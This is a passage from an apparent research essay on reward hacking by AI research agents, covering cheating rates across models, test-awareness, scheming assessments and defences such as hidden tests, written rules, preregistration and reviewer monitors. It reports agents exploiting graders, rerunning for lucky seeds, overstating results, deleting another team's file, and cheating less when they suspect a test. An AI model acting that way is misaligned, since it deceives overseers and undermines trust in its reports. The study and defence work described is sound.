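A comparison between two DeepSeek models supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and learned from the same text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of V3's attempts and 13.9% of R1-Zero's, the highest rate of the 13 models.

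However, the two models were trained differently after pretraining. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, so it never saw the examples of helpful conduct that V3 learned from. Reinforcement learning may have weakened R1-Zero's restraint, or R1-Zero may never have acquired much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% exploit rate on the same tasks, which shows that a developer can produce a capable agent that doesn't take such shortcuts.

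An exploit learned in one programming task needn't affect any other task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits do spread. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training in more varied environments plausibly favours general habits over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly across environments. It can reinforce such a trick up to 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but only up to ten times if there are 1,000. In either case, it could reinforce a general habit in all 10,000 attempts, whether that habit is working out what the grader checks and supplying it, or reading the task carefully and doing it well. The quality of the graders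 helps determine which of these two habits training favours.

Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting suggests that models learn something broader than the exploits themselves. In its experiments, models that learned to reward hack also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research. With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following its instructions. Rogero reports that this has limited the wider damage more successfully than other measures, though it has gaps and nobody understands well why it works. A plausible explanation is that being rewarded for an exploit usually teaches a model that it may disregard what people want, and that it doesn't learn this when it has permission.

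### Changing the agent without changing the model

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the low weight a language model gives to tacit constraints can change without more training. The paper's system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code that surrounds the language model in a research agent. This code determines the model's instructions, its memory and which earlier solution it builds on. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent produced solutions that scored better on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The language model inside the agent was Gemini 3 Flash throughout.

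Srikanth and colleagues then tested three of the agents on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. Each agent had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers measured how much of the speedup remained when they used the programs in training real neural networks, and used the shortfall to identify reward hacking.

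| Agent | Cases with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| The original agent | 55% |
| The best agent after about half the run | 39% |
| The final agent | 32% |
| An agent that people had developed over two years | 39% |

With 38 cases, these rates correspond to about 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is three cases, which could easily be luck, and even the fall from 21 to 12 is not overwhelming evidence. The measure also counts programs that happened to work only in isolation, even if the agent wasn't trying to exploit the test.

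The model stayed the same, so retraining can't explain the decline in hacking. One possible cause is a sentence that the system added to the final agent's instructions, reminding the model that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer approaches that generalize. This amounts to writing down a constraint that a careful researcher would take for granted. The system also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed, though it could have exploited the fault. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites reduced the hacking.

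The paper describes the decline as something the system never explicitly optimized for. This is less surprising than it sounds, because an agent that raises its visible score at the expense of real performance does badly on hidden data. Selecting agents by hidden scores therefore probably favours those that don't exploit visible ones, even on new kinds of task.

### More capable models and newer ones

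If models hack because they don't know the constraints, more capable models should hack less, since they understand better what people want. If models know the constraints but give them little weight, there is no reason to expect that improvement, and a more capable model can find more exploits. The evidence Rogero collects is mixed. Cursor, a coding-tool company, found that more capable models hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except among Claude models, while another benchmark, *SpecBench*, found that more capable models hacked less. Each exception is a single company's models, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter at least as much as a model's ability.

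How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the task. Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to fix software bugs, and that model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. When Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for alignment research, their monitors flagged 2.4% of its methods. The two figures measure different things, but a gap this wide is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to cheat.

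The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals in tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
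| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are imprecise. Faisal puts the plausible values for Claude Opus 5.5 between 1.2% and 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and both Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although that comparison mixes models of different sizes.

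In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its software tasks. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is unknown, but a high rate in one generation evidently needn't persist in the next. Although training may weaken constraints, it can apparently strengthen them too.

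Gray Swan's scenarios are set outside research and cover more than exploiting a score. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Behavior in these scenarios may not predict behavior in research, since an agent that respects its colleagues' files might still pick a lucky random seed.

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model recognizes when it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a planted shortcut, on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Claude Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

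The added line didn't mention cheating or state a rule, so Fable 5.2 could cheat less in response only if it already had some idea of what the testers would object to. In this task, then, the model knew the constraint and gave it more weight when it expected someone to check, much as people do. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers only one task.

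On a broader set of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But peralice also tried a programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, and Fable 5.2 exploited those. It seemed to overstate its results and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. Flaws in research metrics are usually accidental, so letting the newer model search may be less of a safety improvement for a laboratory than its results on recognizable traps suggest.

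## When ignoring human constraints finds better solutions

Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work. A famous case began in April 1982, when the materials scientist Dan Shechtman examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an electron microscope. The electrons scattered into rings of ten evenly spaced spots, so the pattern looked the same after a tenth of a turn. According to the textbooks, no crystal could produce such a pattern.

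Textbooks contained a proof that a pattern of atoms repeating at regular intervals can look the same after 1/k of a full turn only if k is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The symmetry requires 2cos(360°/k) to be a whole number, and for k = 10 the value is about 1.618. The proof is correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. The atoms in Shechtman's alloy had an orderly arrangement that never exactly repeats, now called a quasicrystal.

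The head of Shechtman's research group asked him to leave it, and the discovery took two years to reach print. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued that Shechtman had seen ordinary crystals grown together at angles, which can imitate a forbidden symmetry. This was a reasonable first guess, since such "twins" were common and nobody had seen a quasicrystal before. But Shechtman had looked for twins and found none, and Pauling kept objecting even after other laboratories confirmed the symmetry with X-rays in 1987. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

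A program that scored alloys by the symmetry of their diffraction patterns would have kept Shechtman's sample, along with every twinned crystal that produced the same spots.

### Designs that looked wrong

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved a radio antenna for a 2006 mission of three small satellites. Each candidate was a set of instructions for bending and branching a wire, and a simulation of how well the wire would send and receive signals determined its fitness. The winner looked like a mangled paper clip. In a test chamber, a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design. When the satellites' planned orbit changed, the team evolved and built a replacement in about a month.

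*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* has a category of anecdotes in which evolution exceeded the experimenters' expectations. In one, Antoine Cully and collaborators wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they searched for fast gaits with different amounts of contact between each foot and the ground. They thought walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

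In another case, Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for choosing one of several input signals and passing it on. Some sets seemed to have too few rules for the task. The experimenters suspected that these sets were exploiting a scoring error, so they tested one on every possible input. It got every case right. The software evaluated the rules in a fixed order, and the evolved set relied on that order to need fewer rules. The solution was valid, although it would presumably fail in software that used a different order.

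Nobody could have distinguished these results from Sims's toppling creatures by score alone. Hodjat's team had the same suspicion that exposed Feldt's aircraft controllers, but in this case the suspicion was wrong.

### Overlap Density

AI research agents have also found methods that people doubted would work. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents far outscored two human researchers but also exploited the metric. Wen and colleagues report, without giving a count, that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. They describe most of the ideas as simple and intuitive, but call a few "alien", including one named Overlap Density.

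Overlap Density tries to pick out the weak teacher's more reliable labels for the strong model to learn from:

1. It converts each training example into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from inside the strong model. Examples that the model represents similarly have embeddings close together.
2. It gives each example four scores. The first measures how well a simple predictor, trained on other examples, can guess the weak label from the embedding. The second is the share of neighbouring examples with the same label, and the third is how close those neighbours are. The fourth favours labels about which the teacher was moderately confident, ideally about 89% sure.
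3. It puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with different weights, and keeps the top half of the examples, balanced between the two possible labels.
4. It trains the strong model on that half, using the teacher's labels unchanged.

For instance, the method is more likely to keep an example if nine of its ten nearest neighbours share its label than if only two do. It therefore looks for labels that differ from those of most examples the strong model represents as similar.

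The fourth score is probably the least intuitive, since the obvious choice is to trust the teacher's most confident labels. The agents reasoned that very confident labels may come from a shortcut and very uncertain ones may be noise. Overlap Density recovered 0.75 of the performance gap. Another of the agents' methods, which trained first on the teacher's most confident labels, recovered 0.68, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

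Human guidance sometimes made the agents perform worse. In early development runs, a fixed workflow of proposing, planning and testing did worse than no workflow, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had checked the underlying assumption in a small test. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of which sounded principled but didn't work. These observations come from development logs rather than a controlled comparison, but they suggest that an idea's plausibility was a poor guide to its score.

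Overlap Density may work only on the chat data where the agents found it. The researchers later tried two ideas on mathematics and programming, but Overlap Density doesn't seem to have been one of them.

### Multiplying in fewer than n log n steps

Multiplication is a case where the score is much harder to exploit. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps to about n log n. For million-digit numbers, n² is a trillion and n log n is roughly 20 million, leaving aside constant factors.

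Most experts thought this was the limit. One reason was aesthetic: Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes n log n as pretty enough to be optimal. But in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about

n · (log n)^(1 − ε)

steps, where ε is the tiny positive number 2⁻¹⁸². In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) remarks that most of the other extraordinary results OpenAI released "were at least supposed to be true. This one was not." A mathematician who shared this expectation would have had little reason to spend years looking for such an algorithm.

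The preference for pretty answers was more successful in another case. The same Computational Complexity post describes 2.25 as a plausible optimal exponent for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) because it is pretty. A month later, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25, contradicting the long-standing conjecture that it is 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

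### Why a proof checker makes the search safe

An automated search can safely ignore such expectations when a proof checker verifies the result. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, usually so that a computer can check it, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A program can propose a million absurd arguments, and Lean, the checker most popular among mathematicians, will reject every one that contains a gap. In the earlier formula for the risk of an exploit, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, a sound checker and a correct statement make q zero, so the risk stays at zero however large the search, and absurd proposals waste only computing time.

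The checker can also verify proofs that put human readers off. One of OpenAI's October results proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She calls the central construction "some alien craziness" and the paper almost unreadable without AI help. A reviewer who relied on plausibility might well have given up on the proof, but it came with a Lean certificate.

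The multiplication paper had no Lean proof at first. After two weeks of work, Harvey found the result plausible but had not checked most of the details. Harvey wrote that a formal proof would greatly increase confidence in the result, provided a Lean expert had checked the definitions and the statement of the main theorem. According to Computational Complexity, outside contributors later completed a Lean verification. OpenAI's later result on the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, came with a Lean proof from the start. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider rebuilt and rechecked that proof.

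### What people must still check

Harvey's condition matters because Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

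That mistake would be noticed, because no proof of a false statement should pass. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a formalization of the multiplication problem counted any arithmetic operation as one step, however long the numbers were. Multiplication would then take one step, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a bound far better than OpenAI's. This valid proof of a worthless theorem would be a degenerate solution.

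Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said it did. Checking a formal statement can also be laborious. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups.

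The checker can have bugs too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. A false proof that exploited a bug in one kernel would probably fail in another.

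### How far the metric is from the goal

These cases suggest a principle: tacit constraints are worth most where the metric is furthest from the goal, and least where the two coincide. Suppose a search produces a surprising high scorer, which has a probability d of being degenerate. A constraint rejects a share s of degenerate solutions and a share a of real ones. Accepting a degenerate solution costs H, and accepting a real one brings a benefit B. On average, applying the constraint gains

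s · d · H − a · (1 − d) · B.

If the metric coincides with the goal, no solutions are degenerate and the constraint can only reject good ones. If the constraint rejects 90% of degenerate solutions and 50% of real ones, and a degenerate solution does as much harm as a real one does good, the constraint is worth applying when more than about 36% of solutions are degenerate. If a degenerate solution does three times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 16%.

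The refusal benchmark is at one extreme, because a perfect score almost guarantees a useless chatbot, and a correctly stated theorem is at the other. The antenna is close to the theorem, because engineers understand radio waves well and could measure the finished antenna before launch.

The principle is harder to apply when nobody knows d. A metric can be close to the goal for ordinary candidates and far from it for strange ones, as with Schoenauer's rock layouts, so its track record is weak evidence about d for a surprising result.

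This is a reason to use a plausibility prior differently before and after an experiment. The belief that n log n was optimal did harm when it discouraged people from searching for a faster algorithm, but once there was a new algorithm to check, it only led Harvey to spend two weeks examining it closely. When attempts take few resources and the checks are good, a laboratory can let agents propose implausible methods and scrutinize the results instead.

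The distance also depends on the goal. The number of steps is the right measure for finding out whether n log n is the limit, but a poor one for multiplying faster on a real computer. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are too large for it to help at any practical size. According to 1337isnot1337's *Conditional κ = 0.00300105*, outside contributors have since raised ε to about 0.003, assuming OpenAI's framework is correct. Even without the constant factors, this would save only about 1% on billion-digit numbers. Harvey still considers the theoretical improvement enormous, because for large enough numbers any positive ε saves more than the previous decades of improvements did.

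### Measuring the goal another way

To tell a surprising solution from a degenerate one, researchers can measure the goal by a different method and see whether the solution still works.

| Result | First measure | Another measure | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's toppling creatures | Average speed over ten seconds | Speed after they have fallen | No |
| Chatbot that refuses everything | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | No |
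| NASA's antenna | Simulated radio performance | Performance of the built antenna | Yes |
| Shechtman's alloy | Electron scattering | X-ray scattering from larger samples | Yes |
| OpenAI's multiplication algorithm | Number of steps as n grows | Time on a real computer | Only for the theoretical goal |

One check may not be enough to tell whether a surprising result is real. Suppose that one in ten surprising results is real, and that a second measure passes 95% of real solutions and 10% of degenerate ones. A result that passes then has about a 51% chance of being real. If it also passes a third measure that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the second's, the chance rises to about 91%.

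This independence is hard to get. Wen and colleagues had a second set of test questions that differed from the training data, but in mathematics and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well. The harder programming problems came from the same collection as the easier ones, so a shortcut such as recognizing which language model had written a program could work on both. They recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

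Failure isn't conclusive either. The agents' method may have brought no clear gain in Anthropic's production system only because the researchers tried one simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgements. A laboratory in this position has to find out why the method failed before discarding it. But if it lets the agents keep adjusting the method until the new score rises, that score becomes another target and is no longer an independent check.

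## What this means for alignment metrics and how to write the constraints down

NASA's engineers could build their odd-looking antenna and measure it before launch. Alignment researchers often have no such test, because nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, explain why this makes a misleading score more dangerous in alignment than in most fields. Elsewhere, a mistake that survives one experiment usually shows up in a later one, or when somebody uses the result. Developers who train a model to write better code, for example, soon learn from its users whether it does. An alignment team with an over-optimistic score might learn of the mistake only after its company has deployed a misaligned model.

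Such a mistake could also carry over to later models. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents does much of the research on whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment wrongly clears a model, that model then helps assess its successor.

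The argument is weaker for failures that show up in everyday use. If a sycophancy benchmark were badly wrong, users would notice the flattery and the developer could retrain the model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. The argument applies most to metrics for failures that are rare, severe or absent during testing. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may have no benchmark because it is too new, or too minor in weak models, and still become dangerous in a stronger model.

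### Ten studies with one assumption

A safety assessment combines many results, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that it can be badly wrong even if each result is sound. Their example is ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of scheming before anyone studies it. Each study always clears a safe model but clears a scheming one half the time. If all ten studies clear the model and their errors are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

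Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, in which case they would clear any model. The chance of scheming is then

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.101) ≈ 2.5%,

which is about a hundred times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow when agents do the research, because copies of one model share their weights and training data and so may share their blind spots.

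### Are agents' errors harder to spot?

People make errors in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of agents to be harder to find. Besides shared blind spots, they give four reasons:

- **Errors unlike human ones.** Reviewers may overlook a mistake that no colleague would make, even if it is easy to correct.
- **Pressure to look right.** Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
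- **Volume.** Agents produce more research than people have time to check carefully.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** A solution for very capable systems may rest on concepts that no reviewer can follow.

Their example of an error unlike human ones is the revealing file name "scheming_test.py". An agent gains nothing by choosing such a name, so a monitor that looks for cheating would have no reason to flag it. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from small clues, so a test could reveal its origin in ways a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

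The exploits found so far give this prediction limited support. Most kinds of exploit that research agents used in the 2025 and 2026 experiments have close human precedents. Huang and colleagues also found mostly familiar exploits, which AI reviewers usually caught. The exploits the reviewers missed tended to resemble ordinary research or to be one-offs.

This doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because a collection of detected exploits would contain few of the errors they have in mind. Their reasons also predict different kinds of error. Pressure to look right should produce errors that resemble good human work, and the missed exploits that looked like ordinary research fit that prediction. There is less evidence for errors unlike human ones. For now, a laboratory has more reason to worry about a lucky random seed among a thousand runs than about a mistake no person could have imagined.

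Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to design alignment metrics eventually, and any flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that optimizes it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives an early indication of how well agents design tests. Li, Jin and colleagues asked Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for research agents and make them harder over ten rounds. Working alone, it produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. When given a detailed human specification and selected source material, it produced a different benchmark, on which Opus 5 scored 66%.

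A low score didn't show that a benchmark was good, since an agent could get one by making the tasks impossible. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model review each version. In one case the reviewer found that files meant to contain neutral evidence gave away the answers. They could not have learned this from the scores alone, because leaked answers and easy questions both lead to perfect scores.

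### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a laboratory measures honesty by asking a model 200 factual questions and counting the answers that contain no false statements. Over four years, its researchers try 300 training methods. Experts rate the honesty of each resulting model after long conversations with it, and their ratings agree closely with the score. The laboratory concludes that the metric works and gives it to a team of agents that tries 1,600 methods.

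| Kind of model | Methods from people | Methods from agents | Average score | Average expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives direct answers | 300 | 1,520 | 74% | 72% |
| Gives answers too vague to be false | 0 | 80 | 99% | 15% |

A model of the second kind, asked when a war ended, might reply that wars end at different times for different people. The search would select one of these models because they score highest. The four years of expert ratings contain no information about them, because no researcher ever built one.

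The record would be weak evidence even if agents proposed the same methods as people. When 300 attempts contain no degenerate solution, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% (1 − 0.05^(1/300)). At that rate, a search of 1,600 methods would contain about 16 degenerate solutions. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring proposals that people would make, would mostly avoid the second row. An unrestricted search needs a metric tested on that row. The laboratory could run this test in an afternoon by deliberately training a few evasive models and scoring them.

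### Written rules

The most direct way to replace a tacit constraint is to write it down. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026, first version) describes the briefing each agent received. The briefing defined the failure as a specific behaviour. For hallucination, the model had to assert only what a source supported "while staying useful", which puts part of the benchmark's intent into words. It also stated that refusing, hedging or rejecting everything would not raise the score.

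Other rules strictly prohibited agents from using benchmark data or training on text from a larger model. Before each run, a language model checked the code against these rules. Its approval covered only that exact code, so any edit required new approval, and the scoring program rejected unapproved code.

Chen and colleagues ran no comparison without these rules, so nobody knows how much cheating the rules prevented. Li and colleagues saw few exploits in preliminary trials when the instructions prohibited reward hacking, but OpenAI's o3 kept exploiting METR's task after similar requests. A laboratory therefore has to test whether its rules work on the model it plans to use.

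A rule also closes only the route it describes. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) shows this for technical protections. In its tasks, an agent could raise its score dishonestly by changing the scoring code or by reading the test data. Scripted attacks succeeded in every run when only one route was closed and in none when both were. Agents without a script tried to change the scoring code in about half of their runs and never read the test data. The models were small and old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the scripted results don't depend on the model. The researchers could close both routes because they had listed them in advance.

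### A description frozen before the result

In the August study, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training began. The paper explained the reasoning, cited at least five related works, and described the training objective, data and settings, but gave no results. The system then froze the text and later published it beside the score. Another language model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

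The procedure resembles preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans before they collect data. It prevents an agent from inventing a justification after seeing which method scored well, as psychologists do when they present an unexpected finding as one they predicted. It also gives reviewers a short plan to read, so an expert could reject a proposal to train on only refusals before anyone ran it.

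Freezing the description doesn't prevent selection among many attempts. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues flagged consisted of rerunning an unchanged method, and the description is equally accurate whether or not the run was lucky. But a frozen record lets a laboratory count the attempts and discount the best score accordingly.

### Several benchmarks and a geometric mean

Chen and colleagues scored most failures on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

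c = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

A value of 0 means no improvement over the untrained model, and 1 means a perfect score. With three benchmarks, the overall score is the geometric mean,

(c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3),

or zero if any of the three fails to improve.

In this example, three benchmarks disguise harmful requests in different ways. Benchmark A adds a string of gibberish, B sets up a role-play, and C rewords the request. The figures below are invented.

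| Method | A | B | C | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the model's judgement of harm | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Refuses anything with gibberish or role-play | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a tiny gain on C | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An ordinary average would rank the trick in the second row above the honest method. Under the geometric mean, the trick scores zero, and it would still rank below the honest method if it made a tiny gain on C. But the chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score, because all three benchmarks share the flaw of counting refusals. Adding one benchmark of harmless requests would bring its score to zero, while adding ten more benchmarks of harmful requests would not change it.

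The third row also shows a side effect of the geometric mean, which is very sensitive to noise in a method's weakest result. If luck raises the result on C from 0.01 to 0.03, the overall score rises from 0.20 to 0.29. This gives an agent more reason to resubmit in case noise raises its score.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this protection. One team of agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It also did well on a second benchmark, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a third and −12% on a fourth, where it made the model worse. In a larger experiment, three teams each optimized one benchmark of harmful requests. All three improved their own score, but on benchmarks they had not optimized, their winners were on average almost no better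 or worse than the untrained model.

The study needed separate checks to catch flaws that the benchmarks share. One check rejected methods that damaged general ability, measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But each test had a few hundred questions, so a model failed only if its score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, even though all of them reduced the ability to follow instructions, five by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller decline.

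### Hidden tests

A hidden test doesn't require anyone to name the exploit in advance. In the August study, each failure had a held-out benchmark, which had to involve the same cause of failure in different material. For example, lying under pressure and lying on a user's instructions are different problems, so a test of one is not a fair check on a remedy for the other. The agents could not read the hidden data, which belonged to a separate user account, and the scoring program returned only totals.

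The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on its hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the hidden results were no longer an independent check on the methods they chose. They used Petri for an independent check. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and looks for bad behaviour. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model in nearly every Petri comparison.

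For two failures they also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method about halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the lower half. From the middle to the top, the benchmark score kept rising while the audit hardly changed. Goodhart's law would explain this, but Chen and colleagues give other possible explanations, such as a limit on how safely such small models can behave. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between them. Petri is also a proxy, since an AI model conducts and judges the conversations.

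### Limits on submissions

A hidden test loses its value if an agent can query it repeatedly. In Anthropic's April experiment, Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict cap on submissions, about ten over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed exploits such as picking lucky seeds. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same exploits returned.

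Part of the reason is that the inflation from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. If scores vary at random around the same true value, the best of 1,000 submissions is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high, and the best of ten is still about 1.5 too high. Cutting submissions by 99% therefore removes only about half of the inflation, and it also removes most of the feedback available for honest work. A laboratory would do better to let agents use one set of data freely and score the finished method once on another.

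### New datasets

The other set has to be free of the shortcuts that work on the first. In the April experiment, shortcuts in the data also worked on a second set of questions. The mathematics set, for example, came from a well-known competition, where the most common answer to a problem is probably often right too.

A new dataset from a different field avoids this, since a shortcut for mathematics answers doesn't help to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. This approach uses up datasets, because a dataset stops being new once its results have influenced the next search. Alignment researchers may also have no second dataset to use. For some of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no separate benchmark to hold out and had to divide an existing one.

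### Review by people and models

Reviewers can apply constraints that nobody has written down, but they have to find the fault first. *HackBench*, by Li and colleagues, tests this skill with 169 records of research agents at work, each containing at least one exploit. In 41 of the records, the exploits occurred naturally. For the other 128, a language model inserted exploits into honest records and adjusted the later output to match. The typical record contained more than a million characters and had 264 commands, only one of which belonged to the exploit.

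Language models read each record and listed the commands they considered part of an exploit. The score, called F1, combines the share of listed commands that were really part of the exploit (precision, P) with the share of the exploit's commands that the model found (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged about 65 out of 100, with a precision of 70 and a recall of 73. Muse Wonder scored 61, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53.

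Locating the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a model's score of 65 may understate how often it raises a useful alarm. But every record contained an exploit, so the test can't measure how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent. Li and colleagues also generated the inserted exploits from a list of eight known categories, so a model that does well on them might still miss a new kind.

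People can't practically read every record in full. At 250 words a minute, a record of a million characters takes more than 11 hours to read. If the records of all 1,601 runs in the August study were that long, one person would need about nine years of full-time work to read them. Reading the agents' short papers at five minutes each would take about 130 hours. A laboratory could reasonably have people read the papers, have models search the full records, and have people closely study only the winners and a random sample of the rest.

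### Exploits that nobody has foreseen

When Chen and colleagues searched for models that were safer in ten respects at once, they added four checks to reject models that produced babble (which a judge may rate as harmless), showed more awareness of being tested, became significantly worse in any one respect, or refused too much. Each check blocks a degenerate solution that somebody had thought of. The refusal check proved essential because it rejected the highest-scoring models.

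There could be a fifth kind, since a list of checks is as incomplete as any contract. An open category, like the one in the August study's cheating monitor, covers unforeseen exploits only if the reviewer recognizes them. The tacit constraint is still unwritten, and the laboratory depends on the reviewer's judgement instead of the agent's.

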